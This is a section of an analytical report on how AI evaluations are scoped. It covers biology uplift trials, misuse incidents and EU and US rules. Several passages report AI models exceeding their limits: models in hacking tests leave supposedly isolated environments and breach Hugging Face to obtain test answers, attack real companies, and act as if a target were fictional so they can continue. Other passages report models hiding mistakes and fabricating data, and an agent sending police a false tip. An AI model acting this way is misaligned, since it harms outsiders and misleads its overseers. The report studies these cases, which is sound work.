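Similar trials in biology test whether models can give people a more worrying kind of help. Language models do well on written tests about laboratory work, but a person who wants to make a dangerous microbe also has to handle cells without contaminating them and notice when an experiment is going wrong. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they give them safer tasks that need some of the same skills.

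*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The volunteers had to get bacteria to take up a gene and produce the precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

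Chance could easily produce this apparently large effect. If the model made no difference and four of the ten people would have succeeded anyway, a random split would put at least three of those four in the model group about 26% of the time. After second attempts, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper puts the control group's total at three, although its description of the attempts adds up to only two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so even the lower figure may overstate what people could do with the internet alone.

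The pilot was more useful for showing how a model fails in a laboratory. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues think future trials should focus on recording such details, because they doubt that trials of this kind can be large enough for ordinary statistical tests.

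The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. None had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They attempted five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants got the goal of each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

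Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

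Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

Other measures were somewhat more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing how few people had finished, they also combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95%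 interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models were least useful where mistakes were hardest for a novice to spot. They gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often supplied wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. People with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

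Over the summer, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models did help. Evaluators often ask experts or users how much a model helps, and this result is a reason to run a trial instead.

### Why other biology trials found more

In the same month, February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) reported a very different result. It compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts using the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores. As in the first diagnostic trial, the models often did better alone than with a person.

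The two results are compatible. A novice who answers a biology question correctly may have done little more than copy the model's answer, but laboratory work also requires manual skill, which a novice can't copy from a model.

Writing a plan falls between answering questions and working in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People with a little scientific education wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with a model or with only public tools, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. One group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with one on the second, so the researchers could measure separately whether a model helps someone start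 a plan and whether it helps improve an existing one.

In all four fields, experts sometimes rated the instructions in the plans written with a model as equal to an expert's. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological field. An evaluator who looked only at the quality of the instructions would have warned about all four. Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by the RAND Corporation, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without models from the summer of 2023. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

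The table puts the newer results in order of how close the task was to producing something in a laboratory.

| What people had to do | Trial | Effect of having a model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete biology tasks on a computer | Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Write an attack plan | Gupta and colleagues | Material improvement confirmed in one field of four |
| Complete a typical laboratory task | Hong and colleagues | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (0.74 to 2.62) |
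| Complete all three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 0.79 times as likely to succeed (0.24 to 2.62) |

The effect seems to shrink as the work becomes more physical. But the trials used different people and different models, and the intervals for the laboratory tasks are wide, so the pattern is plausible but not well measured.

### How much weight a null result can bear

A null result, in which researchers find no significant difference between the groups, is easy to misread as evidence that there is no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the control group to finish the core tasks, and specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12%. With a true rate near 6.6%, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of success.

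Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, because easier tasks leave the model little room to help. Such a task is good for detecting a dramatic effect, but if few people succeed with the model either, the trial provides little information about moderate effects. Counting smaller steps, as Hong and colleagues did, partly solves this problem. However, it isn't clear how much more dangerous somebody becomes by getting further through a procedure that they still can't finish.

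The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined person would. Two fifths of those with models never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of struggling cells is an obvious thing to ask about. But people who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so telling everybody to use them more might not have helped. A malicious group could do things that the trial didn't allow, including working together, studying in the evenings and building software around the model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, particularly if someone adds scaffolding or laboratory automation.

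Laboratory trials can also miss help that models give outside the tasks tested. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. If models are most useful for obtaining materials or organising a long project, the trial would understate their effect. The same omissions make the tasks easier than a real attempt, so success in the trial does not mean that a person could make a virus unaided.

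Models have also improved a great deal since Active Site's trial. Most of it took place before GPT-5 came out, and the participants who used that model had it for only the last two weeks. Open-weight models are perhaps 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so people can probably now download and retrain models as capable as those in the trial. A null result from the summer of 2025 is reasonable evidence about novices using the chatbots available then, but weaker evidence about each new generation of models.

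### What an average can hide

Even a large, recent trial that found no average uplift could miss a serious risk if the model helped only a few people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in every 100 participants have relevant skills. A model raises their chance of success from 20% to 60% but does nothing for the other 95, who succeed 2% of the time. The expected number of successes per 100 people is then

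without the model: 5 × 0.20 + 95 × 0.02 = 2.9

with the model: 5 × 0.60 + 95 × 0.02 = 4.9.

In a trial with 75 people in each group, this would mean about two successes without the model and four with it. That difference is too small to distinguish from luck, even though the model has tripled the chance of success for the people most likely to do harm.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one common measure, but giving it to them did not improve their performance on average, because they tended to give its predictions too little weight. The average hid the fact that some radiologists gained from the AI and others lost. AI assistance helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's prediction was confident, and did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

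Biology trials are especially likely to miss skilled users because researchers deliberately exclude them. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant experience, and Gupta and colleagues excluded people with medium or high skill. This makes sense if the main fear is that a model will give dangerous abilities to many people who lack them. But someone with training can spot a wrong DNA sequence, ask a better question and ignore bad advice, so they may benefit from a model that only confuses a beginner. Trained people could also benefit less, since they need less help. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the benefit, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and nearly all the people they checked were beginners.

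### False alarms and false comfort

A model-level test can overstate a risk, because people may be unable to use what the model can do. GPT-4's 92% score would have been a poor predictor of how well doctors did with it, as would high scores on biology tests of what happened in Active Site's laboratory. A developer misled by such a test may restrict a useful model or spend money on safeguards against a risk that is still small.

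A trial in one setting can lead readers to underestimate what a model can help people do in others. A hospital that relied on the first diagnostic trial would have concluded that GPT-4 did little for doctors, but it might have helped them more if they had used it differently. A developer that relied on Active Site's result could similarly miss the risk from a trained biologist or a newer model. Even a trial of a harmful use is use-scoped in this sense, because the researchers choose the people, the tools and the time limit.

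Trust in a model-level test should depend on how much a person has to contribute. In laboratory work, the model can't do the physical steps, so the person's skill limits what the two can do together. In hacking, a model with a terminal can carry out many of the steps itself, so a trial of novices typing questions into a chat window could make it look much safer than it is. The person's skill may also become less of a limit in laboratory work as laboratories automate more of it.

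Trials are slow and expensive, so developers can't run one like Active Site's for every release. They could run model-level tests each time and use an occasional trial to check what the scores mean in practice. It would help if those trials included a small group of skilled people with good scaffolding and plenty of time, and reported that group's results separately. The group would be too small to give a precise average, but even one member who succeeded only because of the model would show that it can make the difference for a skilled person, which a developer couldn't learn from a hundred struggling beginners.

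## Incident reports of models used or acting outside their intended setting

Incident reports describe what happened outside trials, under conditions that researchers did not choose and that sometimes nobody had thought about. They are a poor guide to how often models cause harm. But they concern real events, so a reader can ask of each one whether a test of the stated use, a test of the model itself, or neither would have found the danger.

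### A military chatbot built on Llama

Meta offers its open-weight Llama language models for research and business. The licence ruled out military use (SiliconANGLE, *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use*, 2024). In November 2024, Reuters reported that institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built on Llama anyway (carried by Dawn as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024). Six researchers from three institutions, two of which were under the army's main research academy, had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version to create ChatBIT, which was meant to answer questions on military matters.

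ChatBIT's developers had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, who then led AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could have added much. Her point is fair, though she had an interest in making it. A research paper also doesn't show that any officer ever relied on ChatBIT.

Meta called the Chinese researchers' use of Llama unauthorised, but within days it changed its policy to let US government agencies and defence contractors use the model. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, gives this as an example of a company apparently ignoring its ethical principles. The policy change did not alter the model, but it made military work an intended use for these US users. An evaluator who tested only intended uses would have started on military questions only then, about five months after the Chinese researchers published their paper.

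Meta prohibited military use, so it had clearly foreseen it. A model-level evaluation could have measured how much a small military dataset improved the model, much as OpenAI later did for biology and hacking with gpt-oss. For a model as weak as an early Llama, the result would probably have been reassuring. The case shows that a licence doesn't determine who uses a model, but it is weak evidence that anybody overlooked a serious danger.

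### Coding assistants used for break-ins

Programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write, test and repair software. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacker had used it to steal data and extort money. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the victims included health care, emergency services, government and religious institutions, and that ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also covers North Koreans who used Claude to hold remote jobs under false pretences, and a seller of AI-generated ransomware.

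A second report, in November 2025, described a spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The latest report in the series, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table gives the scale of four of the intrusions.

| Report | Attacker | Scale | The model's part |
|---|---|---|---|
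| August 2025 | One criminal | At least 17 organisations in about a month | Much of the technical work |
| November 2025 | Suspected Chinese state group | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | 80–90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate |
| September 2026 | Suspected Russian state group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Some of the work at every stage |
| September 2026 | Suspected members of an extortion group | Data from about 200 customers of one software supplier | Nearly all of the work |

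In most of the operations in the 2026 report, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents returned. The suspected Russian group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

The model's share of the work differs from the uplift it gives an attacker. If a model does 80% of a job without supervision, one person can do about five such jobs in the time that one used to take, and at 90% about ten. But the November report also described Claude claiming to have found passwords that didn't work, so somebody had to spend time checking. Some of these attackers would also have managed with other tools. Anthropic sensibly tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but nobody can observe the same criminal working without the model.

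A use-scoped evaluation of a coding agent checks whether its programs run and whether it damages the user's files. It wouldn't measure how many companies one person could extort with the agent in a month. A model-level test of hacking skill comes much closer to measuring this. Anthropic had been running such tests since February 2025, six months before it disclosed the extortion case, and the misuse still happened. But early tests of this kind consisted of separate puzzles and were not designed to show what a criminal could do by running the same agent against one target after another.

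The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models and credits their safeguards, although Fable was publicly available for only the last part of the period. A developer that reserved careful testing for its most capable model would have missed the models these attackers used.

Vetting customers wouldn't always have helped either. In one of the 2026 cases, the registered customer was a legitimate business, but attackers had stolen its key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other organisations.

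Investigators detected the Chinese operation from the pattern of requests. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence work, told CyberScoop that they look at many prompts and answers together because "a single prompt might be malicious, might be ethical". Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same point about phishing emails. A test before release could show that Claude was able to do the work, but investigators needed records of its use to tell that somebody was doing it for a bad purpose.

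### Image models and pictures of real people

People use image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux to turn written descriptions into pictures. Both are open-weight, so anyone can fine-tune them on photographs of a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched two websites where people share fine-tuned versions of these models. They found almost 35,000 that imitated identifiable people, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of them. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

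The researchers relied on the sites' labels and descriptions, many of which indicated that the variant was for making intimate images, and couldn't see what people made. One download might produce thousands of pictures or none, so the 15 million downloads measure interest in the variants rather than the number of victims.

Testing the original model would have missed most of this, even if the testers had asked it for nudes of real people. The Instagram user wasn't in its training data, so it couldn't generate her likeness until somebody fine-tuned it, which takes a handful of photographs and a good home computer. An evaluator could have discovered this in an afternoon by fine-tuning the model on photographs of a consenting colleague, but only if they expected people to modify the model after downloading it.

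Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. In late December 2025, it became easy to have Grok edit pictures that other people had posted. Users asked it to show women, and sometimes children, in bikinis or less, and Grok published the results in its replies. Users didn't have to download or retrain anything to do this.

Two estimates of the volume appeared in January 2026. The New York Times put it at 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put it at about 3 million sexualised images of people in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figures are compatible, since the periods differ and the second covers men and children too. The campaign group sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images, so its figure for children rests on about 100 pictures and could be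 off by roughly a fifth either way through chance alone. Readers also can't tell from a count of finished images how many of the people in them had agreed.

After more than a week of protest, xAI restricted the feature to paying users, and then said it had stopped Grok from undressing real people. EU law has since banned nudification apps.

Grok's intended use included editing photographs, even those of strangers, for anyone on a large social network. A tester who took that description seriously would have tried the offending request right away. A model-level test would have shown that the model could make the images, but not that it would make millions of them. To foresee that, testers had to consider the product, which let users edit photographs in other people's posts and showed the results directly to an audience.

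### Harm before anybody deploys the model

Korzekwa warned that advanced AI could do damage while its developer was still testing it. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed such a case. It was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment it thought was isolated. The models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They targeted it because it might hold the answers to the test, and they took the answers from its live database.

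According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so an evaluator who started from its intended use would have listed almost no risks to test.

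Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes similar incidents that the company found by reviewing its own records. In a partner company's exercises, models were told to break into a fictional target. They were also told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name and reached several hundred rows of its data. Another published malicious software that was installed on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security firm, and the model then used the firm's credentials. A third model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

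AISI deliberately left internet access on when it tested Claude Mythos 5, which was its usual practice then but no longer is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the bounds of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Some cases occurred outside hacking exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes models that ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms, and obtained data restricted by a fee or an access check. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local governments. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State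 Department processed.

Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip claiming to remember somebody who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked the message as spam and nobody had forwarded it to the police. Officers learned of it only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, nearly twelve weeks after the tip was sent. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

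Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the October cases minimal, which seems right for the false tip. A detective might have spent days on the tip if the spam filter had been less strict.

OpenAI has also disclosed milder cases. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as models hiding mistakes and making up data. Such behaviour could mislead a company that relies on AI for its own research long before it misleads any customer.

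No evaluation of a finished product would have found these problems, because they arose before the product existed or outside it. Model-level testing didn't prevent them either, partly because the testing itself caused several of them. To improve elicitation, testers had weakened the models' safeguards and let them run, for between about 10 and 34 hours in Anthropic's hacking cases. Such a run is also a deployment context with very little oversight, and nobody had evaluated it as one.

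Hacking exercises had also shown only that these models could break into systems, not when they would. In its September reassessment of the incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning that a model would attack outsiders to solve a puzzle. It had never set an exercise that could not be solved within its bounds and that gave mixed signs about whether it was real. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. So a model-level test could have found the problem if someone had thought of the situation beforehand.

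A little thought about the task might have been enough to foresee the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which barred logging in, creating accounts, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive. They didn't bar sending forms. Someone who had looked at fifty random web pages would have seen plenty of forms and might have wondered what the model would write in them.

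### Counting and choosing the cases

Most incident reports don't give a denominator, the number of times the same thing could have happened but didn't. The hacking exercises are a partial exception, and they show how much the incident rate depends on the choice of denominator.

| What the investigators counted | Total | Runs that harmed or affected outsiders | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | About 1 in 5 |
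| Runs in Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 | About 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts in Anthropic's September review | About 481 million | 7 | About 1 in 69 million |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the rows cover different kinds of runs. AISI gave one capable model a hacking task with the internet open. Anthropic's July review covered many models and exercises, and its September review added a vast amount of ordinary training and testing in which a model had no reason to attack anybody. The first rate is the useful one for somebody about to run a test like AISI's, though with only 43 runs the true figure could be from about 11% to 35%. It would be very misleading as an estimate of how often Claude attacks strangers in general.

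Threat reports have no such totals and include only selected cases. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. They are therefore useful for learning what misuse is possible but nearly useless for estimating how common it is, and the expected-harm sum requires both kinds of information.

The reports also lean towards models that a company hosts, because the company has records to search. The Chinese military project came to light because its own researchers published a paper, but people who use a model for extortion don't publish their work. A simple count of incidents could therefore make hosted models look more dangerous than open ones because companies monitor their use.

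Developers' own accounts can also be wrong in ways that outsiders would struggle to notice. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and it regretted relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It had also found a fourth incident, in transcripts that the first search missed. The September summary mentions that one model deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account had left out.

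Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction and giving METR access to investigate. But two of the three organisations in the July report hadn't noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic had yet to reach the third, so the public would have had no account of the incidents without Anthropic's. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence because the victim detected it and announced it before OpenAI did. Similarly, AISI published its own report on its test of Mythos 5. Developers also have some incentive to disclose incidents, because an alarming story about hacking, though embarrassing, advertises how capable the model is.

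### Whether a better list would have been enough

Someone who favours scoping by intended use could accept all of these cases and still defend the approach. Product-safety assessors are supposed to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the stated purpose. If the failures were foreseeable, the developers wrote careless lists and should write better ones.

This argument looks stronger than it is because almost anything seems foreseeable in hindsight. A fairer test is whether someone had described the danger in writing beforehand. Meta's licence mentioned military use. Anthropic was testing for hacking before it reported the extortion case. Kapoor and colleagues had described sexual deepfakes nearly two years before people used Grok to make millions of them. By that standard, most of the misuse was foreseeable, and in Grok's case the danger was so close to the advertised feature that the misuse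 was hardly unexpected. The same was true of Character.AI, whose terms allowed 13-year-olds to use it.

The argument works less well when foreseeing a use doesn't tell the evaluator what to test. Suppose the developer of an open image model adds "somebody will retrain this to make pictures of a particular woman" to its list of uses. To find out how easy that is, the developer has to retrain the model and look at the results. To assess "somebody will use this to break into companies", a developer has to give the model tools and enough time. A careful enough list of uses therefore requires model-level tests like these, which removes much of the disagreement between the two approaches.

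A longer list of misuses also takes more effort to test, and incident reports don't show how much of that effort would be wasted. They record only the misuses that happened, not the hundreds that someone could have listed but that never occurred. A developer who had tried to test every plausible misuse of Llama in its first year would have spent most of its effort on things nobody attempted. By contrast, testing Grok with one obvious request would have been enough.

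The incidents during testing are the hardest to blame on a careless list of uses. Korzekwa had foreseen the general danger, but no list of customer uses, however long, would have included the developer's own staff asking an unreleased model to solve a puzzle. The developer would have had to list the evaluation itself as a setting where the model could do harm.

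## How current rules and evaluation frameworks set the scope

A rule that starts from a list of customer uses has the same weakness. Lawmakers and companies have tried three ways to set the scope. Some rules start from a system's intended use, others from the underlying model, and others from a level of ability judged dangerous. The EU's AI Act uses the first two, and the leading American developers have adopted the third for themselves.

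### Rules that start from a use

The AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes selecting job applicants and triaging emergency patients. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the company putting the system on the market) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

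The provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks of using it as intended, estimate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce both, and test the system against metrics chosen beforehand. These steps make up the full product-safety method, including the assessment of foreseeable misuse, which testers often leave out. The Act's definition of misuse includes "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems", so a provider should consider at least some of the tools that customers might attach.

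None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for use by public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

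The Act also gives providers two reasons to describe their products narrowly. Dessislava Savova, a partner at the law firm Clifford Chance, told CEE Legal Matters that the provider of a general-purpose system could argue that it hadn't designed the system for a high-risk use, unless its own documents mentioned that use. Under the Act's rules on changes of purpose, a customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider must help with documents, known faults and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that the system is not to be made high-risk, so one sentence in the instructions can leave the customer without the information it most needs for its tests.

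The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. Once an organisation has set up its policies, it maps the context by recording a system's intended purposes, its users and the settings where it will run. It then measures the risks it has found and decides how to manage them. The framework also covers effects beyond the intended use, but an organisation is unlikely to test for a risk it missed during mapping.

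### Rules that start from the model

The AI Act's second set of duties applies to general-purpose models, which the Act defines by what they can do "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Developers of all such models must complete some paperwork, but only those whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them for severe dangers. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk.

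The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. In a statement that week, quoted in Fortune (2026), it listed the systemic risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. According to Euronews (2026), most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks by considering the model's abilities and tendencies, the tools it might have, and what has gone wrong with similar models. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen and use them to guide the tests.

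The Code sets unusually specific requirements for elicitation. Evaluators have to adapt the running time, scaffolding and tools, and use fine-tuning where it helps. They must at least match both what the attackers in a scenario could get out of the model and the tools and software that the developer expects ordinary products to use. A developer that ran its agent once with a small token budget would fall short on both counts. Intended use therefore sets a minimum for the tests but does not limit them.

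Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can take on a developer's duties, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm BCLP. The Commission's 2025 guidelines judge this by computing power, so the modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of what the original training used. Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to that threshold. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples, which takes only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

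In the United States, the main laws come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on the European inquiries, notes that retraining counts towards this total. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and assess catastrophic risks, including risks from using a model internally. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction, a crime committed by an AI without meaningful oversight, or loss of control. Developers must also publish each new model's intended uses, but these don't limit the risks they must assess, and SB 53 lets them choose which tests to run.

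As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. An earlier version mixed the two kinds of rule. Wang and colleagues point out that this version defined AI as a system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which describes a credit-scoring tool, while its provisions on stolen model weights were clearly about generative models.

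Congress has not yet passed anything comparable. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in December 2026 that three major proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Company frameworks start from an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and specify what the company will do once a model has it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release if a model reaches the "High" level, and during development if it reaches "Critical". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" and uses earlier warning levels to give the company time to respond.

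Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed the most. The February 2026 version dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind, and separated what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular risk reports. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. These positions are understandable for competing companies, but they mean a threshold can change for reasons unrelated to the model.

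Evaluators need a more precise standard than "meaningful help to novices". Gupta and colleagues compared the frameworks and found that they share three requirements: the users must not be experts, the model must make it possible to produce and use a weapon reliably, and its help must be at an expert's level and make a material difference. They then defined each term. For example, a non-expert in biology had passed at least one college course in a relevant subject but had not finished a degree in such a subject. An attack counted only if it was intended to cause at least 100 casualties.

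Such definitions make a test repeatable but narrow its scope. An attack that injured 60 people could be catastrophic under SB 53, yet too small for Gupta and colleagues' scenarios and far below the thousands of deaths or grave injuries that OpenAI calls severe harm.

NIST's voluntary draft guidance on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, revised in January 2025, advises developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, measure the risk before release, and watch for misuse afterwards. Gupta and colleagues cite its advice that evaluations should imitate the context in which people are expected to use the model. For misuse, that means imitating the context in which an attacker would use it.

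### How the rules handle the four routes

The table shows what each approach covers when a model leaves its intended setting.

| Route | Starting from a use | Starting from the model | Starting from a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone repurposes the model | Whoever gives it a high-risk purpose must assess it | The developer looks for severe risks whatever the purpose | The same, but only for risks the company tracks |
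| Someone downloads and retrains it | Works if the downloader obeys the law | The developer should test for this before release, if the model is large enough | Depends on whether the developer has a framework |
| Someone adds tools | Covered if foreseeable, in a high-risk system | Signatories of the Code must match likely attackers' tools | Depends on the company's elicitation and safety margin |
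| Unplanned people use it | Covers foreseeable misuse, in a high-risk system | Strong on attackers, weaker on children and patients | Much the same |

The approaches miss different risks. Rules about use can require someone to examine how a hospital treats its patients, but they have little effect on a criminal who has downloaded a model. Rules about models and thresholds work better against the criminal, provided the model is large and the developer cooperates. However, they rarely require anyone to examine an ordinary product built on an average model, and most products are probably like this.

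### Whether the AI Act covers testing before release

The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, says the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Huxiu commentary concludes that if a developer has no plans to release a model, the duties to evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents may never start.

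The incidents during hacking tests in the summer of 2026 made this question urgent. The exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The Act's definition adds to the difficulty because it describes real-world testing as testing a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had tried to keep its models inside a simulation, and breaking into Hugging Face was not their intended purpose. On a literal reading, the exception for real-world testing may not cover the kind of accident people would most want it to cover.

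Lawyers have found other ways to bring such models within the Act. A company can count as having put a model on the market even if it only uses the model internally. The law firm Weil explains that internal use is out of scope only if the model isn't essential to providing a product or service and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of a company's code might well be essential. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, then tests them against objections based on the research exemptions. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because they only use it internally.

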